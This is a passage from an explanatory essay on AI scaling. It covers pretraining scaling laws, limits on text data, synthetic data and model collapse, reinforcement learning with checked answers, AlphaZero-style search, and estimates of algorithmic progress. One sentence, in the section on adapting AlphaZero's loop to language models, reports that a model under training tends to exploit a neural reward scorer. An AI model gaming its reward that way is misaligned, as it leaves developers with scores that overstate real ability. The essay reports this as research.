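The model in the last row of the table uses a hundred times Chinchilla's compute and has half its reducible loss, the part of the loss above E. Halving it again would take another hundredfold increase in compute. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.937 means it gives the correct next token a probability of about 14.4 percent (the geometric mean over all tokens). The first hundredfold increase raises this to 16.3 percent, and a perfect predictor would reach 18.5 percent.

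The constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The published fit implied that the best models should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. The new fit gives about 20, which matches Hoffmann's other two methods and the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

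With the corrected constants (E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366), Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157, and a hundred times the compute lowers it to 0.069. Halving the reducible loss still takes about fifty times the compute, down from a hundred with the old constants. The advice to enlarge model and data together still holds. But the correction raised E by about 0.13, which is as much as a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss under the old constants. Nobody can observe E directly, so how much further pretraining can lower the loss is much less certain than the slope of the curve at sizes people have tried.

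Loss can be forecast fairly accurately over moderate increases in compute. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) predicted the loss of a 22-billion-parameter model to within 1.1 percent from runs with at most a thirty-third of its compute. An error of 1 percent in the total loss is a larger share of the reducible loss, about 8 percent for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight curvature in their results, so projections from very small models differed from those from larger ones.

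Enthusiasts can therefore point to a curve that has been predictable over many orders of magnitude, though sceptics can object to the resources each further step requires. The curve also doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Roberts and colleagues varied the share of training documents that another language model had rewritten. Among their large runs, the one with 32 percent rewrites did best on general web text. For maths and code, they estimated that rewrites alone would be best. Replacing all the natural text with rewrites lowered the maths loss from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte. A developer who picked the model with the lowest general loss would probably have passed over the one that was best at maths.

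### Why predicting text might teach reasoning

Gwern offers the usual explanation for why a network trained to predict text would learn to reason, which is that once it has learned the easy patterns, it can predict people's writing better only by modelling their reasoning.

Another explanation for why networks learn general rules is that they have too little room to memorise their training text. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and its predicted loss leaves about 2.8 bits of each token unpredicted. Memorising the text would therefore mean storing about 56 bits in each parameter, but a parameter typically takes up only 16 bits. A rule that applies to thousands of sentences uses that space much more efficiently. Lack of room doesn't explain why Nanda's small transformer learned a real procedure for addition, though, because it had plenty of room to memorise.

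A rule can be useful without involving reasoning, which is a problem for both explanations. Language has many shallow regularities, such as which words tend to occur together, and learning more of them also lowers the loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand requires reasoning, and that a model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 10 percent to giving them 90 percent. Its average loss falls by about 0.002 nats, less than 2 percent of the fall the table shows for the hundredfold increase, even though its reasoning has improved greatly. The model could lower its loss as much by getting slightly better at predicting punctuation, with no improvement in reasoning.

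Some evidence suggests that the gains do not come only from quirks of the training text. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell along with the loss on the training source. Books and Wikipedia are still human prose, though, so this result doesn't resolve the doubt about shallow regularities. Chinchilla's exam results are more relevant to that doubt. By the formula, its loss is only 0.057 nats lower than Gopher's, yet it scored clearly higher on MMLU, although many exam questions test knowledge as much as reasoning.

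### How much text there is

If training data has to grow as fast as the model, pretraining will eventually need more text than people have written. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. The estimate starts from roughly 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It assumes that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of this, after removing duplicates, without much harm to performance. It counts the remaining text several times, because a model can usefully train on the same text more than once. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens at the time and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. On that trend, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

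Pretraining can scale much further before that point. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute. With Hoffmann's constants, the formula predicts a reducible loss of about 0.05 for such a model, a fifth of Chinchilla's, though it may not be reliable so far outside the range of the experiments.

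But developers often train a smaller model on much more text than Chinchilla's ratio, because a small model is cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) says developers now use up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 150 billion parameters would use up the entire stock of text with a hundredth of the compute needed at Chinchilla's ratio.

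Elon Musk has claimed that AI developers have exhausted all human data, and Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disagrees, pointing out that developers have trained almost all their models on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including what search engines don't index, contains 3,100 trillion tokens, and that the video on it is equivalent to another 1,350 trillion. Developers could not freely use all of this data, and nobody knows how much an hour of video would teach a language model.

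### Getting more out of the same text

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Developers may therefore have far more compute than fresh text to use it on. The simplest response is to train on the same text again. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier findings that training on the same text for up to about four passes works almost as well as training on new text. Further passes help meaningfully up to about sixteen and not at all after forty.

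Beyond some point, repetition does active harm. Kim and colleagues allowed themselves only 200 million tokens but as much compute as they liked. With the standard recipe, too many passes made the models worse on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Two changes helped:

- They increased weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Larger models then did steadily better, approaching an estimated limit of 3.43 nats.
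- They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the two combined. They also trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's benefit, so most of the extra compute goes into training and little into running the model.

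Training sets used to grow 2.4 times a year, so a fivefold saving in text would make up for less than two years of growth. The main experiments used about 1/50,000 as much text as the largest training sets of 2024, although extrapolations by Kim and colleagues suggest that the saving persists at larger scales. The problem now has a benchmark, slowrun, which fixes the text at 100 million tokens and leaves compute essentially unlimited, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026).

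Developers can also have a language model rewrite existing documents, for instance as questions and answers, and train on a mixture of originals and rewrites. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared such mixtures in over 1,000 training runs. With one third rephrased text and two thirds web text, models at larger data budgets reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone. Rephrased text by itself was no better than web text, and textbooks generated by a model were clearly worse. But the web text was unfiltered, so some of the speed-up may have come from cleaning up bad pages, which ordinary filtering also does.

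Roberts and colleagues began with filtered educational pages and still saw a benefit from adding rewrites. With 32 percent rewrites, their large model's loss averaged 0.983 bits per byte across 16 text sources, compared with 1.061 for natural text alone. The large model also predicted 10 of the 16 sources better than the rewriter did, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. Its average was slightly worse than the rewriter's 0.972, and the widest gap was on code. The rewriter was trained on better collections of code and maths than the large model was, so its rewrites probably passed on some of what it had learned from them.

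A second experiment removed that advantage. The natural text was limited to 5 billion tokens, and the rewriter was the same size as the model being trained and had been pretrained on those same tokens. For a 3-billion-parameter model, training on the natural text alone gave worse results after three passes. Mixing in rewrites beat the best run on natural text alone at every size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. Since the rewriter had seen no other web text in pretraining, most of the gain presumably came from better use of the same text.

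### When models learn from models

Model-written text has a bad reputation as training data mainly because of one result. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) showed that models degenerate when each generation learns from the output of the last. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes this as a gradual loss of information about the real data over successive rounds.

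*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) gives the simplest case. Someone fits a bell curve to data, draws a sample from the curve, fits a new curve to that sample, and repeats the process. A finite sample tends to miss rare values, and no later step puts them back. The spread of the curve shrinks towards zero, until every value drawn is practically the same.

Pretraining normally isn't a closed loop like this. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when each generation's output was added to the real data instead of replacing it. Later work is less reassuring. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one team that found collapse even in mixtures of real and synthetic data, and another that argues that adding to the existing data only delays collapse, so each round may need fresh human data. Researchers disagree partly because some define collapse as errors that grow without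 limit and others define it as a loss of variety. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but also cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

The pretraining experiments fit that reading fairly well. After a single round of training, Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rephrased documents, which stay close to a human original, but mixtures containing textbooks that a model wrote from scratch showed the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The theory applies less directly when someone checks the output before training on it, because throwing out wrong answers adds information the model did not have.

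### The slowdown dispute of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Sutskever thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and might be no better at tasks such as coding. OpenAI employees and other researchers blamed a shortage of good data, and said that synthetic data was making new models resemble old ones.

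Neither report showed that the scaling law had failed, because nobody published Orion's loss. By Hoffmann's constants, the law predicts that ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by only about 29 percent. A model that matched this prediction exactly could still have disappointed people who were hoping for another improvement as large as the last one.

A year later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called his company "squarely an age of research company". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* records that he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, with another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. The dates are loose, since in 2024 he had placed the age of scaling in the 2010s. His company has less money than its rivals, so it benefits if ideas matter more than compute. Some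 people also thought he was making a stronger claim than he was. According to The Decoder (2025), he clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. This is an argument against "scaling alone", and it is compatible with further gains from pretraining.

Pretraining has changed since then, and AI progress as a whole has not stopped. Roberts and colleagues describe rewritten documents as a standard ingredient of pretraining data. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent achievements includes a proof about a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. These achievements do not settle the dispute over pretraining, because developers also improve their systems in later stages of training and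 let models work longer on each problem. The leading companies rarely publish the sizes, token counts or losses of their best models, so outsiders can't work out how much of the improvement came from better base models. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of good text fairly smoothly by training systems on data from the systems' own interactions, in simulations and in the real world.

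## What reinforcement learning and search add

Reinforcement learning trains a network on its own attempts, so unlike pretraining, it can teach solutions that nobody has written down. In board games, reinforcement learning and search improved each other, which took programs from random play to superhuman strength. Language models have so far used only part of this method.

### One round of training on checked answers

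The best-known published case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers took a base model and trained it with reinforcement learning alone, which produced a model called R1-Zero. They used verifiable rewards, meaning that a program checked the answers. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 separate attempts at a question, each consisting of some reasoning and a final answer.
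2. A program scored each attempt by comparing a maths answer with the known one or by running code against tests. Attempts also earned some reward for using the required format.
3. The training code subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. This number is the attempt's advantage.
4. Gradient descent made every token of the attempts with a positive advantage more likely and every token of the others less likely. A limit kept any one update from changing the probabilities too much.

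Suppose a correct attempt earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 were correct, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this happens with a substantial fraction of questions.

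The method is crude because every token in a correct attempt, including those in false starts and irrelevant remarks, gets the same credit. Training favours useful steps over useless ones only because the useful ones appear more often in successful attempts.

On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school maths competition, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's reasoning grew longer over the run, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although the researchers had rewarded only correct answers and the right format. They think the base model already had much of what this required. Its pretraining text contained a lot of maths and code, so it could produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

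### At most one bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail verdict gives the model at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculates how this amount depends on the model's success rate. A verdict provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. It provides an average of 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10 percent and 0.08 bits at 1 percent, because predictable failures provide little information.

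Ord estimates that for most of pretraining, each token of text offers a model about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-token attempt graded only as right or wrong offers at most 1 bit in total, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less. For tasks that take a million tokens, it is 3 million times less.

R1-Zero's training consisted of 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Recording whether each attempt was correct would take less than 0.7 megabytes. By comparison, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain its base model come to about 5.5 terabytes at 3 bits per token.

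So little information could raise the score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent probably because the base model was already close. By Yudkowsky's measure, making an outcome five times as likely takes only 2.3 bits. A model that had never seen any mathematics would need far more, and it would almost never produce a correct answer to learn from. Even a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a group of 16. The rest of the time it learns nothing from that problem, much as gradient descent learns nothing from a long parity problem.

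Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, which it may not reach in either kind of training. Developers can also give partial credit, which makes each reward more informative. One bit about whether a solution worked is usually more useful than one bit about the wording of a web forum comment. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning will make models very good at the tasks they train on and add much less to everything else. R1-Zero fits this so far, since it trained on reasoning problems and remained limited at writing and answering general questions.

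### How AlphaZero turned search into training data

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, starting from random moves. AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well. Its network takes a board position and produces a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of who will win. The program doesn't simply play the most probable move:

1. It explores lines of play from the current position, preferring moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far, or that it has hardly tried.
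2. At the end of each line, the network estimates who is winning, and the program uses that estimate to revise its rating of every move along the line.
3. After many lines, it chooses its move according to how often it explored each one.
4. When the game is over, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its estimates come closer to the actual result.

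Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The program explores 800 lines and finds that the opponent can punish the first move five turns later. It explores the first move 160 times, the second 600 times and the third 40 times, so training moves the network towards 20, 75 and 5 percent. In similar positions, the network will now favour the second move immediately, and the program can use its 800 lines to look for something better still. Wang and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's strength to a network and a search that trained each other, not to deeper search alone.

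This gives the network far more feedback than the result of each game alone. A game of 200 moves supplies 200 sets of improved move probabilities but only one result. The search derives this extra information from the rules of the game, so nobody has to provide it. Self-play also keeps the difficulty about right because the opponent is always equally strong. The program therefore wins about half its games, the rate at which each result provides the most information.

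### Which parts carry over to language models

| Part of the loop | Board games | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Trying a step | The rules give the next position exactly | Adding a line of reasoning is just as easy, but actions in the world need a real or simulated environment |
| Judging a finished attempt | The rules determine the winner | Reliable for formal proofs, and fairly reliable for numerical answers and software tests, but not for essays or business plans |
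| Judging an unfinished attempt | The network learns this from its own games | Much harder, because a promising line of reasoning can fail at any later step |
| What the network learns to imitate | The search's preferences at every move | Mostly whole attempts that passed the check |
| Keeping the difficulty right | The opponent improves along with the program | Someone has to supply harder problems |

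DeepSeek's researchers tried a tree search like AlphaZero's and gave it up. Text offers far more possible next steps than a board game, and they couldn't train a network to judge partial solutions well enough to guide the search. R1-Zero therefore learned from whole attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* also says that the team avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because the model being trained tends to find ways to exploit it. Software engineering tasks took so long to evaluate that the team did little reinforcement learning on them, and the final R1 model was not much better at them than DeepSeek's previous one.

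Formal mathematics comes closest to a board game, because a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI system produced, many of them formalised in Lean. They also suggest that models that reason at length are plausibly already producing better training data for their successors. Developers who train a new model to immediately give the answers an older model reached through long reasoning are repeating much of AlphaZero's training loop. But the new model will also learn the older one's mistakes unless a check removes them first.

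Developers can also use a language model to guide a search without training the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, searches for computer programs this way. It gives a language model some of the best programs found so far and prompts it to change them, then runs the new programs, scores them automatically, and adds the good ones to the pool for the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best known general method had needed 49. Genewein and colleagues also credit it with improvements to circuits in production chips.

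The language model supplies the good prior that blind search lacks, and each small improvement becomes the starting point for the next. However, someone has to write the scoring program, and it has to give higher scores for partial progress, which a problem like parity doesn't allow. The search also doesn't permanently change the language model, so its discoveries stay in the program it found unless developers later train a model on them.

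### Paying for training or for thinking time

An AlphaZero-style program can play better if its network is trained more or if it searches longer before each move. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in his 2021 paper *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* by training many agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search compute. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training compute would replace about a 225-fold increase in search compute. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* puts that figure at roughly 1,000.

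A developer pays for training once but pays for test-time compute every time someone uses the model, so a company with millions of users has good reason to train more and search less. Someone with one very valuable problem may prefer to let an existing model work on it for a long time.

For language models, the effects of reinforcement learning and test-time compute are hard to separate, because much of the training teaches a model to make good use of longer reasoning. In one comparison of a base model with a reasoning model, Ord found that reinforcement learning helped somewhat at the same reasoning length, but helped much more by letting the model reason usefully for about 30 times as long.

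### The S-curve and its ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this kind of training. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 maths problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training, and every 100 updates they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. The share of correct attempts followed an S-shaped curve:

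R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For the main recipe, the fit gave a ceiling of 0.610, a steepness of 1.92 and a midpoint of about 2,500 GPU-hours, when the model has made half of its possible gain. According to the formula, it makes 79 percent of that gain by 5,100 hours, 93 percent by 10,200 and 98 percent by 20,300. Another run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely.

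It's tempting to read the ceiling as the most that reinforcement learning can do for a model, but Khatri and colleagues moved it in several ways:

- Allowing longer reasoning raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, and so did using larger batches.
- A larger model had a ceiling of 0.710. It overtook the small model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.
- With an earlier recipe, doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Small rounding differences between the software that wrote the attempts and the software that trained on them had been spoiling the updates.

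A plateau therefore applies to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. Someone who saw only the run that levelled off at 0.52 could easily have concluded that the model had reached its limit, when rounding error had caused the plateau. The extra compute also went into repeated passes over the same problems, so new or harder problems might have raised the ceiling further.

The S-shape is also partly an assumption. Khatri and colleagues chose it because it predicted the results of their long run better than a power law did. The power law's estimate of the ceiling was 1.0 or 0.74, depending on where the fit began. But an S-curve always has a ceiling, so the fit would have returned one even if the pass rate had kept rising slowly. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, which suggests that noise has little effect on the estimate but doesn't show whether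 the curve continues in the same way at a thousand times the compute.

Still, the result is evidence against the idea that developers can improve any model indefinitely by running the same training for longer. When the training recipe stays fixed, returns diminish quickly, and further progress comes from larger models, better methods or new problems.

### How expensive further scaling would be

Ord's estimate for the leading models is more pessimistic. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Multiplying test-time compute by 100 raised o1's AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent. Multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The reinforcement-learning trend is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in test-time compute would take about 10,000 times as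 much reinforcement-learning compute. A later chart for o3, the next model, fits this fairly well, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

Companies could afford such increases because they started with little reinforcement learning compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1 percent of the total training cost, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9 percent. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord concluded in October 2025 that the other leading companies could perhaps make one more tenfold increase cheaply.

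He also estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He treated a hundredfold increase in pretraining as equivalent to a thousandfold increase in test-time compute, then squared the thousand. Replacing the thousand with the 225 from Jones's Hex experiments would give about 50,000. Both results are impractically large, but the difference shows how rough the method is, and an exchange rate from Hex may not apply to language models.

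Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the numbers. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no figures on the compute axis. Better training recipes also make the line steeper, and the one Khatri and colleagues developed had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's method on comparable tests. A similar gain in OpenAI's models would remove the whole difference between 10,000 and 100, but Epoch AI notes that those experiments were much smaller than the training of o1 and o3, so the comparison is only suggestive.

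It also objects that the cost of reaching any given level of ability has been falling by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, so a task that is too expensive today may be cheap in two years, and that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of test-time compute. If that is right, converting reinforcement learning compute into an equivalent amount of test-time compute understates its value. Ord's argument is strongest for training that uses the same methods on the same kinds of problem, and considerably weaker as a forecast of what developers will get once they change both.

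### Whether the training creates abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing abilities more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

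Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 16 to 45 percent. If each model gets 128 attempts at each problem and only one has to succeed, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92 percent chance of solving the second, for an average of 96 percent, while the trained model averages 50 percent.

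Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of several sizes, on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on single attempts rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

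A base model given enough attempts might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On one maths benchmark, the base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 out of 25 such problems. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since code can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

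They also checked whether the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions, and found that it was. This check is less convincing because it used only two problems and averaged over all the tokens in a solution. If a solution of 5,000 tokens depended on a single step that the base model would take once in a million attempts, that step would change the average by only about 0.3 percent, so the check could easily miss a real discovery.

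By contrast, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model, however many attempts the two were given. That suggests pass@k can detect newly acquired abilities. Yue and colleagues blamed current methods for reinforcement learning's failure to have the same effect, and left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake its base model.

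*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Nvidia, argues that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities it did not start with. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 updates on a broad mix of reasoning tasks, with several measures to keep the training stable. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Khatri and colleagues, whose own longest run was about six times larger, describe the paper as showing that the model learned solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities. Such a small model had plenty left to learn, so the same method might do less for a large one.

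*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test. The researchers invented a set of operations on strings of letters and taught a model to carry out each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one operation to the result of another. The model learned to combine pairs of operations it had never seen together, and to handle longer chains than any in its training. The skill also transferred to a different kind of task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to imitate solutions from the same data produced none of these results.

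Later work suggests that both sides may be right, but under different conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This could explain why Yue and colleagues saw no new abilities in models trained mostly on standard maths problems.

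### What would separate the two readings

Greater reliability can amount to a new ability when a task is long. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would probably fail every time in a test of 1,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the accuracy of each step to 99 percent, the model will succeed 37 percent of the time. A user would say that the model had gained an ability, though it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

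A better experiment would therefore test individual steps. Researchers could take a solution that only the trained model finds, give the base model the correct solution up to each step, and measure how often it continues correctly. If the base model takes every step reasonably often, training has only made it more reliable. If it almost never takes one of the steps, the trained model has, for practical purposes, learned something new.

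The experiment would also need problems whose solutions cannot have appeared in pretraining, and a comparison model that learns by imitating the base model's successful attempts. If that model does as well as the one trained with reinforcement learning, selecting good attempts explains the improvement. The string experiments come closest to this design so far, and their results support the view that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways. Nobody has published a comparable test on a leading model.

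If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, developers will need better pretrained models to get much closer to superintelligence. If it can combine old skills into new ones, each round of training can put harder problems within reach. Even then, someone has to supply those problems and a trustworthy way to check the answers, which the rules of the game provided for AlphaZero.

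## How much of the progress came from new methods

AI systems have improved partly because developers used more compute and partly because researchers found better ways to use it. How much each contributed matters for the argument about superintelligence, because companies can't buy discoveries the way they buy compute.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. If one model reaches a certain score with 10^24 operations, and a model released a year later reaches the same score with a third as many, efficiency has tripled.

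Few models have exactly equal scores, so researchers usually estimate the rate statistically. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) does this with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It adds the date to Hoffmann's formula for the loss, so that a later model counts as if it had more parameters and more training text than it had. Fitting the formula to the data shows how fast this adjustment grows. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. The uncertainty range is about 1.8 to 6.3 times a year.

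*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models by capability instead of loss. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the paper combines many of them into one scale that can rank models never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the paper's main estimate of progress from new methods as about 6-fold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold across model families. Two other ways of analysing the data gave 10-fold and 20-fold.

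The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks was falling. For each of several scores, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gives 57-fold. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

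### Why the estimates differ so much

Scher measured catch-up, which is how fast the training compute needed for an existing ability falls. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the output of a large one, and the large model's compute doesn't count towards the small model's total. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. That is a thirtyfold gain in catch-up, but it wouldn't have helped anyone build a model better than the original.

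Another difference is that the 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while Scher's models also benefit from later training. Many of them reason at length before answering, which raises their scores but shifts some of the compute from training to test time. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* added that newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind. Some of the lines are also based on very few models. At an index score of 45, six models released within seven months imply a gain of about 30,000-fold a year. Without the line for that score, the weighted average would fall from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

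Statistical fits like those of Ho's two teams have a different weakness, because they tend to assume that all developers are equally efficient at any date. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can confuse the effects of compute and methods. Parker Whitfill argues that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of one such estimate. The Epoch AI post, whose author worked on some of these estimates, calls this a potentially devastating objection. The post's best guess, counting all stages of training, is still growth of about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

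### Dividing the credit

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from new methods. Genewein and colleagues use yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better methods. At these rates, a developer who can afford a training run of 10^26 operations this year can afford one of 3.75 × 10^26 next year, and better methods make that run equivalent to 11.25 × 10^26 operations with this year's methods.

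Because the three factors multiply, logarithms are a natural way to divide the credit. By this measure, new methods account for 45 percent of the year's growth, higher spending for 38 percent and cheaper hardware for 17 percent. If methods improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, their share would be 58 percent. Scher's figures don't belong in this calculation because they don't show how much further the leading developer can get.

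*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes a smaller share of progress at the frontier to new methods. It analyses 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates the effect of training compute from the effects of release date and developer. Compute explained 77 percent of the best model's score in the earliest part of the period and 88 percent in the latest. The paper estimates that the compute used to train the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

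They found that methods mattered much more for models that needed less compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a fairly low score on the same exam fell 50-fold. The effects of new methods are therefore much easier to see in the compute needed for an adequate model than in the progress of the best model, which mostly reflects increases in compute.

### Four kinds of new method

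New methods help in quite different ways:

- Some let deep networks train at all. Backpropagation multiplies slopes layer by layer. If every layer shrank them by a fifth, the slope at the start of a 100-layer network would be about five billion times smaller than at the end. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so the signal can get past the layers without shrinking. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network so that they neither explode nor fade away.
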